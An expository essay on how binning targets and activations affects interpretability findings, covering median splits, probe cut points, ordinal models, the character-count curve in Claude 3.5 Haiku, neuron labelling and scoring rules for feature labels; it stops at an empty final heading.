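In 1993 Scott Maxwell and Harold Delaney showed that splitting two correlated predictors at their medians can make an effect appear where none exists. Some researchers have defended median splits as cautious, arguing that an effect must be strong to survive the loss of information, but that reasoning fails in this case.

In an example from MacCallum and colleagues with 100 cases, the outcome correlates 0.70 with the first predictor and 0.35 with the second, and the predictors correlate 0.50 with each other. In an ordinary regression the second predictor has no effect, because its correlation with the outcome is exactly what its overlap with the first would produce (0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35). After median splits on both predictors, the second has a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02).

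The false effect appears because splitting the first predictor discards where each case falls within its half. The second predictor carries some of that lost information, so the regression gives it a nonzero coefficient. For normal variables with these correlations, the second predictor's standardised coefficient is as follows.

| Predictors split at the median | Apparent effect of the second predictor |
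|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.10 |
| Only the first | 0.15 |
| Only the second | 0.00 |

Splitting only the first predictor distorts the result most here, which is consistent with a general warning from Vargha and colleagues that splitting one predictor can inflate an effect more than splitting two.

The same error can arise when a researcher tests whether a neuron responds to harm or to the length of a text. Suppose it responds only to length, and longer texts tend to be more harmful. If the researcher controls for length by sorting texts into "short" and "long", harm will appear to have an effect of its own. Controlling for actual length avoids the error when the neuron's response is linear in length.

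### Where the cut points go

Equal-width bins divide the range of a target into equal intervals, while quantile bins each hold the same number of examples. Hand-set cut points come from the researcher's judgement or from convention. The three methods can produce very different targets when the values are skewed.

If numbers from 1 to 1,000 are distributed log-uniformly, a third are below 10 and two thirds are below 100. One artificial layer could encode every number up to 100 exactly but have the same activation for all larger numbers. A second layer could encode every number above 100 exactly but have the same activation for all the others. The table shows the best accuracy a three-class probe could reach on each layer.

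| Cut points | Share in each bin | Guessing the largest bin | Layer exact up to 100 | Layer exact above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width: 334 and 667 | 84%, 10%, 6% | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| Quantile: 10 and 100 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Hand-set: 100 and 500 | 67%, 23%, 10% | 67% | 90% | 100% |

With equal-width bins, the first layer scores no better than guessing, although it identifies two thirds of the numbers exactly. With quantile bins, the first layer scores perfectly and the second layer looks worse. For each set of cut points, a probe's score depends on how well it detects differences near the cuts, and differences elsewhere don't count.

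Giving the three bins equal weight in the score removes the advantage of guessing the largest bin. With equal-width bins, the first layer can then score 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. But the second layer still scores higher than the first with equal-width bins and lower with quantile bins, so the ranking still depends on the cut points.

Quantile cut points also change with the sample. For numbers spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, they would be at 334 and 667, the same as the equal-width cut points. MacCallum and colleagues cite a similar warning that median splits can make the "high" groups of two studies incomparable. A text with the same rating in two collections could count as harmful in the milder one and harmless in the more severe one.

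### What each kind of probe tests

A binary probe succeeds if one flat boundary separates the two categories. With more categories, an ordinary classification probe computes a separate weighted sum for each, so it does not require the categories to be in any order. An ordered-logit probe is stricter. It computes a single weighted sum, w·h, and compares it with a series of rising thresholds:

P(category k or lower) = S(τₖ − w·h), with τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ …

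Here S is the S-shaped curve that converts a number to a probability, and each τ is a threshold fitted to the data. The probe assumes that one direction orders the categories, but not that they are equally spaced. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting these models.

The results can differ, for example, if a layer with two activations places four categories of number a quarter-turn apart on a circle: small at (1, 0), medium at (0, 1), large at (−1, 0) and huge at (0, −1).

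| Probe | Best result with equally common categories |
|---|---|
| Binary, small or medium against large or huge | 100% correct |
| Four-class | 100% correct |
| Ordered-logit | 75% correct |
| Linear regression on 1, 2, 3 and 4 | R² of 0.80, with predictions of 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 |

No direction puts all four categories in order, because small and large are opposite points, as are medium and huge. Any direction along which medium is above small therefore has huge below large. The four-class probe is perfect because each category has a direction along which it scores higher than the other three. The binary result is also perfect, but it doesn't measure the order within each half. The regression probe has an R² of 0.80 but does not separate small from medium at all.

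Comparing an ordered probe with a multi-class probe on held-out data can help detect a bent code. If the multi-class probe does clearly better, that suggests no single direction orders the categories well. Similar performance is weaker evidence that the code is straight, because a curve can bend and still advance steadily in one direction, as a helix does along its axis.

A model can also separate two categories in every context without having a single direction for the step between them. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 image models on the step from two to three in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They paired similar images of two and three, subtracted their activations and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. Within each kind of picture, the differences agreed better than chance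 in every model. A direction taken from one kind of picture beat chance on another in only 46.9% of comparisons.

### Sentiment without the middle

Two common sentiment datasets remove the middle of the scale before binning the rest. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains sentences from film reviews, which people rated from very negative to very positive. Its two-class version, SST-2, drops the neutral sentences. Amazon polarity labels one-star and two-star reviews as negative and four-star and five-star reviews as positive, and leaves out three-star reviews. The labels therefore record only whether an opinion is positive or negative, in texts that clearly express one.

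Leaving out texts with middling sentiment makes a readout look better without changing the readout or the activations. Suppose sentiment and the readout are normally distributed, and the readout has an R² of 0.50 over all texts. If we drop the middle third of the texts by sentiment, R² rises to 0.60, and accuracy at telling positive from negative rises from 75% to 83%.

Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, describe this inflation in psychological studies that keep only people with very high or very low scores. They see one clear benefit in choosing extreme cases, because it makes a linear relation easier to detect when a study can include only a fixed number of cases. The benefit disappears if researchers collect the middle cases and then discard them. They also reject the common defence that middle scores are less reliable, since many psychological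 tests measure people near the middle best. But that argument concerns tests with many questions, and a single three-star rating may well be more ambiguous than a five-star one.

Dropping the middle can also hide curvature, which is a more serious problem for probing. Suppose a layer has negative texts at (−1, 0), positive texts at (1, 0) and neutral texts at (0, 3). The second activation doesn't help separate negative from positive texts, so a probe trained only on those texts ignores it and assigns neutral texts a value of 0, midway between the two groups. But in the layer, neutral texts are further from both groups than the groups are from each other. The probe would also assign 0 to a review at (0, −3) that mixes strong praise with strong complaints. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the probe's training data whether the model represents sentiment as a line with neutral in the middle.

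### Treating ordered ratings as measurements

The opposite mistake is to keep all the categories but treat their numbers as evenly spaced measurements. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) examined articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert" scales, on which people choose from ordered options such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data used a method that treats the numbers as evenly spaced. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can create false effects, miss real ones and reverse which group appears to have the higher mean.

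They recommend ordered-probit models, which work like ordered logit but assume normally distributed noise. In these models, each person has an underlying opinion, and fixed thresholds turn it into a rating. Suppose opinions of film A have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 3, opinions of film B have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds between star ratings are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

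| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean opinion | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Share giving five stars | 57% | 50% |
| Share giving one star | 12% | 0.1% |
| Mean star rating | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Film A has the higher mean opinion but the lower mean rating, because the scale stops at five stars and can't record how much its admirers liked it. Real ratings can produce the same conflict. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* reports a pair of films for which the metric and ordered-probit models gave strong differences in opposite directions, and the ordered-probit model fitted the ratings much better.

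The ordered-probit model fits better than the alternative, which supports using it, but its ranking of the films still depends on opinions having a bell-shaped distribution. Film A has more ratings at both extremes, so neither film stochastically dominates the other, and we cannot tell from the order of the ratings alone which has the higher mean.

A regression probe trained on star ratings makes the same assumption of equal steps. Its loss also penalizes a prediction of 6 for an ecstatic five-star review, whereas an ordered probe can give that review a very high score without penalty. Liddell and Kruschke warn that an analysis that treats the ratings as measurements offers no sure way to detect such errors. A researcher therefore also has to fit an ordered model and compare the results.

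### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Very fine bins can reveal structure that a single graded target hides. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters have appeared since the last line break, even though tokens vary in length and carry no character count. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and reinserted them at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the correct count at every token.

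A linear probe for character count reached an R² of 0.985 after an early layer. Gurnee and colleagues also treated each count from 1 to 150 as its own category and analysed the categories in several ways. Many studies would have stopped at the probe result and reported a "character-count direction".

The researchers averaged the activations for each count and applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. It took six components to account for 95% of the variance, whereas one would account for nearly all of it if the averages lay on a straight line. The averages formed a continuous, twisting curve that resembled a helix in the first three components.

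They also averaged the activity of each feature in a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers. Ten features rose and fell smoothly with the count. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts covered wider ranges, much as number neurons in monkeys have wider tuning curves for larger numbers. Two or three features were active at a time, and their combined activity could closely reconstruct the whole curve.

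The 150-class probe had a typical error of 5 characters. The linear probe's R² implies an error of roughly 4 or 5 characters on lines of these widths, so accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished the two probes. They differed in their weights. In the 150-class probe, the weights for neighbouring character counts were similar, those for counts further apart pointed in partly opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart were similar again. The average activations and the features' directions had the same pattern, so the probe's training did not create it.

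According to Gurnee and colleagues, the curve lets the model keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations stay about the same size. On a straight line, 150 positions would either be too close together to distinguish reliably or require some very large activations.

Representing the count as a curve also lets the model compare it with the width of the line. Attention compares them through the product of a query and a key. If count and width were single numbers, this product would be larger for larger numbers. A count of 60 on a 100-character line would give 6,000, and a count of 40 on a 45-character line would give 1,800, although the second line is much closer to full. With curves, an attention head can rotate one onto the other so that the product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. The directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about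 0.25 before this rotation and almost 1 after it.

A single linear target would have missed this mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress, partly because of the target's shape and partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a blend of position and line width. They learned what to look for from the crosscoder's features, then used the fine bins to find the shape of the code.

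Coarse bins would have hidden the curve as well. The averages of two bins always lie on a line and those of three on a plane, so showing all six dimensions of a curve takes at least seven bins. With cuts at 50 and 100, the feature for 35 to 55 characters would have looked weakly active in the first two bins instead of strongly active in a narrow range. But fine bins need many examples of each value, and a concept such as harm has no natural unit like one character.

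### When bins help

One of the best reasons to bin is that separate categories don't impose an order. In the character-count study, the 150-class probe's labels didn't encode that 41 is closer to 42 than to 140, so the similarity between neighbouring counts had to come from the activations.

Bins also reveal neurons tuned to the middle of a range, which a ranking by linear correlation misses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for the middle third of a set of evenly spread numbers and 0 for the rest. Its average activations in three equal bins are 0, 1 and 0, which shows the peak. A median split would miss it because the average is 1/3 in both halves.

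For an ordinal target, quantile bins have the further advantage that any increasing recoding leaves each example in the same bin, so a probe trained on the bins gets the same labels from n as from log n. Equal-width bins don't have this property. Quantile bins also limit the influence of extreme values. If one number in a dataset is a million and the rest are below 1,000, it can dominate the squared error of a regression probe, but quantile binning gives it the same label as the other numbers in the top bin.

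Even so, a median split is not a good default. Replying to a defence of median splits by Dawn Iacobucci and others, Rucker and colleagues argue that regression on the original values is preferable even under the defenders' assumptions. *Stop Splitting Hairs* (Hemelstrand and Inoue, 2025) reports six simulations of language research in which splitting a variable in two almost always made estimates less precise.

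MacCallum and colleagues accept splitting a continuous or count variable into two groups in two rare cases. The first is when a separate statistical analysis has found two distinct groups and a clear point between them. The second is when a count has many zeros, such as cigarettes smoked per day. The split between smokers and non-smokers is real, but it discards the differences among smokers. The number of errors in a computer program might have a similar distribution, so a researcher probing for it could first classify programs as correct or faulty and then predict the number of errors in the faulty ones.

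A binary target also makes sense when the model's decision is binary. When Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, the next word either fits on the line or doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues found that, near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary derived from average activations ranked a token that should be a line break above one that should not 91% of the time.

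## Activation ranges and the label a neuron receives

An analyst can also bin a neuron's activations instead of the concept's values. Most methods for labelling neurons set a single threshold near the top of a neuron's activations and ignore everything below it. Moving the threshold often changes the label. The neuron may respond to several concepts, or to one concept in varying degrees, and the change of label alone isn't enough to tell which.

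### Network Dissection

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method for labeling neurons in image-recognition networks. Such a neuron computes a value for every position in an image, so its activation is a coarse map. The method requires images in which people have marked the area covered by each concept, such as "car" or "sky". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes the procedure for a single neuron.

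1. Collect the neuron's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% reach.
2. Mark the positions at or above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the positions that are both marked and covered by the concept, and divide by the number that are either.
4. Use the concept with the highest score as the label.

If a neuron marks 100 positions, cars cover 300, and 60 are in both groups, the score for "car" is 60/340, or 0.18.

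As with quantile bins, the label depends only on the order of the activations. The lowest 99.5% affect the label only by falling below the threshold. In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended the method to short formulas that join concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT, and kept the same threshold. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold in stages to include the top half of the activations, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common.

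### Labels for five ranges

La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the best three-concept formula for each range. They chose the ranges with K-means, which groups values so that each is close to the mean of its group. A shortcut reduced the time for one formula search from about an hour per neuron to under two minutes, which made it practical to give each neuron five labels.

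In ResNet18, a standard image network, low activations tended to be labeled as general things such as buildings or sky, and higher activations as more specific objects. Neuron 455 had labels for streets in more and more specific settings. Neuron 368 had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

Many labels in the lowest range were strings of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recurred across many neurons. Untrained networks produced such labels in every range, so La Rosa and colleagues call them default labels, meaning the labels their search returns when activations are random. The table shows how common default labels were, the average overlap score in ResNet18, and the share of the network's predictions that changed when the researchers masked the activations in one range.

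| Range | Overlap score | Default labels, ResNet18 | Default labels, DenseNet161 | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% | 13.8% |

The lowest range has the best overlap score but the least informative labels. Large areas overlap by chance. For example, if a range covered 34% of all positions and an unrelated label covered 54%, the score would be 0.26. DenseNet161's activations can be negative in the layer tested, so values near zero fall in its middle range, as do most of its default labels. In both networks, labels are more informative for activations further from zero.

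Masking the top 0.5% of activations, the part that Network Dissection uses, changed 12.9% of predictions, no more than masking range 2 did. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the network uses the full spectrum of activations. The result shows that a range can affect predictions even if the method finds no good label for it. But the ranges probably contain very different numbers of activations, and the researchers did not compare masking each range with masking the same number of randomly chosen activations. The similar percentages therefore don't show that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one, or that the labels describe what the network uses.

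Some of the pattern may also come from the method. Lower activations tended to surround the objects where higher activations occurred. A layer's activation map is coarser than the annotations, and La Rosa and colleagues mention interpolation as one way to enlarge it. Interpolated values fall off gradually around each peak, so a neuron that responded only to cars would have intermediate values on the road beside them, and its middle range could receive the label "road".

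### Intervals around a concept's average

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, start from the concept and look for the range that goes with it. Their method, NeuronLens, applies to language models, and by "neuron" they mean one entry of a layer's output. The concepts are the classes in a labelled dataset, such as the World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech articles in AG-News. For each class they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activation, and assign the class the interval

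[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

With τ set to 2.5, the activation range covers 98.8% of a normal distribution. In Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2, activations within a class were close to normal for almost all neurons.

The test of the intervals compared two interventions on the 30% or 50% of neurons with the largest average activation for a class. One set those neurons to zero for every text. The other set a neuron to zero only when its activation was inside the interval for the target class. The table gives the drop in classification accuracy in percentage points.

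| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, interval | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Masking the interval harmed the target class about as much as masking the whole neuron, but it did less damage to the other classes and to Llama's general ability to predict text. On AG-News, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with interval masking and to 12.8 with full masking. Interval masking could not have spared the other classes if all the classes had identical activations, so their activations must differ. In Llama, though, accuracy on the other classes still fell by 48 and 66 points, so interval masking was far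 from removing a single concept.

The results depend on τ because a wide interval also captures activations from other classes. The table gives the share of another class's activations that fall inside the target's interval, assuming both classes' activations are normally distributed with the same σ.

| Distance between the class means | τ = 1 | τ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 99% |
| 1σ | 48% | 93% |
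| 2σ | 16% | 69% |
| 3σ | 2% | 31% |
| 4σ | 0.1% | 7% |

An interval that contains nearly all Sci/Tech articles may still contain mostly other articles. If four classes are equally common and the other three have means 2σ from the target's, only 32% of the texts inside the interval belong to the target class at τ = 2.5. At τ = 1 the share is 59%, but the interval misses about a third of the target class.

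Haider and colleagues varied τ on GPT-2 with AG-News. Accuracy on the target class fell from 90% at τ = 0.3 to 61% at τ = 2.4, then hardly changed. Accuracy on the other classes stayed above 93% up to τ = 2.4 and fell to 88% at τ = 4.5. A value around 2.5 is therefore reasonable for this intervention, but it doesn't mark a boundary in the neuron's activations. As τ grows, the method turns into masking the whole neuron.

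The paper's abstract describes the overlap between concepts as minimal, which fits some of the data much better than the rest. For BERT on DBPedia-14, 86% of pairwise overlaps were below 25%. For Llama on a dataset of emotions, only 4% were below 25%, and 42% were above 75%. According to the limitations section, the distributions still partly overlap.

### Weak activations of sparse-autoencoder features

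Sparse autoencoders produce features that are easier to label than neurons, but their labels also fit strong activations better than weak ones. Templeton and colleagues examined this for four Claude 3 Sonnet features that they chose for their straightforward labels. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus graded how well the label fitted about 1,000 activating passages. The strongest activations all fitted their labels well, and the fit worsened as activations weakened.

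The weak activations were often related to the label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes. Activation strength could reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example the passage is. The autoencoder could have separated the features imperfectly, or other features that are not quite at right angles could interfere. The label could also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low strengths. A slightly wrong label needs rewriting, but if strength reflects confidence, the label is already right at every strength.

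They are not very concerned about the weakest activations, because rounding these down to zero can make a feature more specific without greatly increasing the autoencoder's error. They add that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. La Rosa and colleagues found that masking almost any range of activations had similar effects, but they masked each range as a whole, and many weak activations can add up to a large effect.

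### Making features binary

If weak activations are the problem, one remedy is to train features that can only be 0 or 1, as Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did with sparse autoencoders in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. For each token, the encoder keeps the k features with the highest activations, and an extra step sets every positive value to 1. The decoder then adds the direction of each active feature at full length and leaves out the rest. The researchers also trained binary transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a multilayer perceptron's output from its input.

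One feature from the researchers' ordinary transcoders responded to different kinds of text depending on how strongly it activated, which is the problem they hoped to remove. They sorted its activations into ten equal groups by strength. In the top seven groups, the feature responded to documentation text inside Python code. In the bottom three, it responded to a wide range of passages with no code in them.

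Binary features received better labels on average. When a language model used the labels to predict where features were active, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones at every layer and every k on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. As is usual with binning, the binary transcoders reconstructed less accurately, and substituting one for the original component harmed SmolLM2's predictions more than substituting a continuous one did.

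The gain in interpretability also disappeared on this model once the researchers weighted each feature's score by how often it was active. Some binary features were active very often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. In a hypothetical set of 100 features, if 99 score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and one scores 0.3 and is active on 50%, the plain average is 0.89 and the weighted average is 0.40.

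Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once held in weak activations moved into these frequent features. Binary coding is one way this could happen. Suppose a direction must be represented at eight equally common strengths, from 0 to 7. Three binary features that add 1, 2 and 4 can reproduce all of them, and each is active half the time. But the feature that adds 1 is active at strengths 1, 3, 5 and 7, so no label describing an amount would fit it. Seven features meaning "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on would be easier to label, but on average 3.5 of them would be active at once instead of 1.5. Training that limits the number of active features therefore favours the three-feature code, even though it is harder to label.

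The result may not hold for larger models. In a single training run on SmolLM2-1.7B, binary transcoders still scored higher after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another. Even so, Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary features for most purposes. They suggest that future designs mix binary and continuous features, since some concepts may be a matter of degree and others may not be.

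### The scale type of an activation

Whether an activation range is meaningful depends partly on which transformations of the activation are admissible. A feature in a sparse autoencoder contributes f·d to the reconstruction, where f is its activation and d is its direction vector. Making f ten times larger and d ten times shorter leaves the reconstruction unchanged. It also preserves the ratio between two activations of the same feature, which suggests a ratio scale. Comparisons between different features can change, however, because each feature could have its own unit.

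Templeton and colleagues fix the unit by reporting a feature's strength f multiplied by the length of its direction d. A strength of 2 with a direction of length 3 and a strength of 20 with a direction of length 0.3 both give 6. This product is the distance the feature moves the reconstruction, so features can be compared if one accepts the units of the activation space. They also use the product in the training penalty, which prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by shrinking every f and lengthening every d.

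A feature strength of zero has a special status because sparse autoencoders aim to leave most features out of any given reconstruction. The reconstruction formula alone does not give zero this status, since adding 5 to every value of f and subtracting 5d from the constant c leaves the sum unchanged. The feature would then have a strength of 5 on every token where it had been 0, which is nearly all of them. Without the distinction between active and inactive, the formula would allow any recoding af + b with a > 0, as on an interval scale.

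Neurons that set negative sums to zero, as in the ResNet18 layer, can also be measured in different units without changing the network's output, for example by multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. The entries that Haider and colleagues study can be positive or negative, and an entry at zero is not necessarily inactive. The researchers' intervals shift and stretch with the activation, so they would suit an interval scale, but setting an entry to zero has a larger effect when its usual value is far from zero. As a check, they also replaced activations with the average from ordinary text. On Llama with DBPedia-14, this raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8 for whole neurons and by less than 0.7 for intervals, so the advantage of intervals does not depend on using zero.

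Methods for choosing ranges also use different information about the activations. Equal-sized groups and quantile thresholds depend only on the order of the activations, while k-means depends on the distances between them. For activations of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best k-means division into two groups puts 32 alone in the upper group, but after taking logarithms the upper group is 8, 16 and 32. Similarly, the interval μ ± σ includes the activation of 1 on the original scale but excludes it on the logarithmic scale. Changing the scale could therefore change the label an analyst gives to the upper group or the interval.

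Doubling a feature's activation f doubles its contribution along d, so f measures that contribution on a ratio scale. It doesn't necessarily measure the concept in the feature's label on the same scale. Twice the activation doesn't necessarily mean that a passage is twice as much about the Golden Gate Bridge, or that the model is twice as confident. Without evidence about how differences in activation correspond to differences in the concept, activations support at most an ordering.

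### Several concepts or one graded concept

Under both readings, labels should change with activation strength. If a neuron's activation rose steadily with the size of a number, and annotations called numbers small, medium or large, its three ranges would receive three labels, just as if the neuron represented three concepts. The bell curves Haider and colleagues found are equally ambiguous. A neuron that tracked how commercial a text is could have average activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for sports, world, technology and business articles, with a similar spread around each average.

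Haider and colleagues also looked at example texts from the middle and edges of some intervals. For one Llama neuron, texts near the middle of the Sci/Tech interval were about microchips, and those near the top mixed technology with business, such as new pricing plans for wireless internet access. The researchers take this as a sign that different concepts occupy different regions, but a graded quantity would also produce mixed texts between two groups. The evidence is weak either way because the language model that summarised the texts was told which part of the interval they came from. It also chose among the dataset's own classes, so it could not report a gradual change.

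La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, though they describe this count as subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. Much of the increase could come from giving each neuron five labels instead of one. If every label independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of neurons would have at least one such label.

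Individual cases are easier to judge. The street labels of neuron 455 form a natural progression, which suggests that the neuron represents one graded concept. Neuron 368 probably responds to several concepts, because it is hard to name a quantity that would order closets, windmills and amusement parks. The scattered passages in the bottom three groups of the Python feature do not fit either interpretation well and may reflect interference.

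Blind ratings would give better evidence. Raters could judge how well passages from the whole activation range fit the top label, without seeing the activations. If the feature encodes one graded concept, the ratings should rise with activation inside the lower ranges too. If it encodes several, passages in the lower ranges should fit the top label no better than random passages do. This test needs only the order of the ratings.

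Combining concepts in one input would test whether each has its own range. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 times the strength of "windmill" plus 2 times the strength of "closet", with both strengths between 0 and 1. A closet at full strength gives 2, and so does a windmill at strength 0.4. An image with both at full strength gives 7, outside the usual range for either. The neuron encodes both concepts, but you can't tell from its activation alone which one is present, and the ranges only reflect how strong each usually is. If activations instead stayed in a concept's range as that concept became more or less prominent, the case for labelling ranges would be much stronger.

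If closets and windmills are separate concepts, other neurons in the layer should distinguish them even among images that activate this neuron equally. But separate features for separate ranges could still represent one graded concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has ten features for different ranges of a single character count. An analyst would need to check whether the features overlap in order, as those ten do, or respond to unrelated inputs.

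## How the scoring rule affects the rating of a label

After one language model (the explainer) writes a label for a feature, a second model (the scorer) usually checks it. The scorer sees the label and some texts, but not the activations, and predicts where the feature is active. The label's score measures how well these predictions agree with the true activations. Some scores compare the sizes of the activations, others their order, and others only whether the feature is active, so the same label can do well on one score and badly on another.

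### Simulation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the scoring method now called simulation. They used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

1. Run a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and pick the excerpts with a neuron's highest activations.
2. Rescale the positive activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with these numbers and ask for a label.
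3. Give the scorer the label and an excerpt without activations, and have it predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line. Multiplying all the activations by a positive constant or adding a constant doesn't change it, but other transformations that preserve their order usually do. Simulation, which uses this correlation, therefore treats activations as an interval scale.

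The scale also matters in step 2, before any scoring. If a neuron's maximum is 200, an activation of 4 is rescaled to 0, so the explainer gets the same input as it would for no activation. Taking log(1 + a) of each activation a before rescaling would turn the same 4 into a 3, and the explainer might then produce a different label.

OpenAI's summary of the project reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Even labels that scored well were often inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) audited the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained. Their labels had a precision of 0.64, meaning the neuron was active in only 64% of the cases where its label implied it should be.

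### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two simpler tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and judges, yes or no, whether each one fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the label.

A common way to score both is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher answer than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. For yes/no answers this simplifies to

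AUC = 1/2 + (share of yes among positives − share of yes among negatives) / 2

If the scorer says yes to 80% of the active texts and 20% of the inactive ones, the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5.

Purity measures how well a feature's activation predicts whether a text contains the concept in the label. The scorer rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. Researchers then discard the 1s, rank the remaining texts from highest to lowest activation and compute the average precision. For each text rated 2, they calculate what share of the texts ranked at or above it are rated 2, and then average these shares.

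Discarding the 1s removes the partial cases, which are needed to show whether activation rises with the degree of a graded concept. Leaving neutral reviews out of a sentiment dataset has the same drawback. Suppose six texts, from the highest activation to the lowest, have ratings of 2, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0. Purity is 1.00 without the 1s, 0.95 if they count as present, and 0.83 if they count as absent.

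### Which scores change with the scale

The table shows what happens to each score when a researcher applies an increasing recoding to the activations and keeps the label and the scorer's answers fixed.

| Score | What it uses from the activations | After an increasing recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pearson correlation | sizes | usually changes, unless the recoding is linear |
| Simulation, rank correlation | order | unchanged |
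| Detection | which texts count as active | unchanged |
| Fuzzing | which tokens count as active | unchanged |
| Purity | order | unchanged |

The rows for detection and fuzzing assume that any cut-off for "active" is transformed in the same way as the activations. All five scores describe activations on existing texts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such activations do not in general determine the effect of editing a feature.

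Suppose a feature's activations are 0 for a recipe, 1 for an obscure monument, 2 for an ordinary bridge and 10 for the Golden Gate Bridge. The scorer makes different predictions from each of three candidate labels. Detection counts any prediction above 0 as a yes.

| Label | Predictions | Pearson, a | Pearson, log(1 + a) | Rank correlation | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, especially famous bridges | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
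| The Golden Gate Bridge | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.984 | 0.893 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Landmarks, especially obscure ones | 0, 3, 2, 1 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

"The Golden Gate Bridge" has the highest Pearson correlation on the original scale, but "Landmarks, especially famous bridges" has the highest on the log scale. The logarithm shrinks the gap between 2 and 10, so a label's correlation depends less on how well it distinguishes the strongest text and more on how well it separates the weaker ones. The original scale is suitable for measuring a feature's contribution to an autoencoder's reconstruction, but that is not a reason to prefer it for describing how the feature responds to landmarks.

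The other two scores avoid this dependence by using less information. The rank correlation is 1 for the first label on either scale, even though the label's predictions rise in equal steps while the activations jump from 2 to 10. Detection gives a perfect score even to the third label, which gets the degree backwards. Purity would also be 1 for both landmark labels if the scorer rated all three landmarks 2 and the recipe 0.

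### Why rank correlation is not a simple fix

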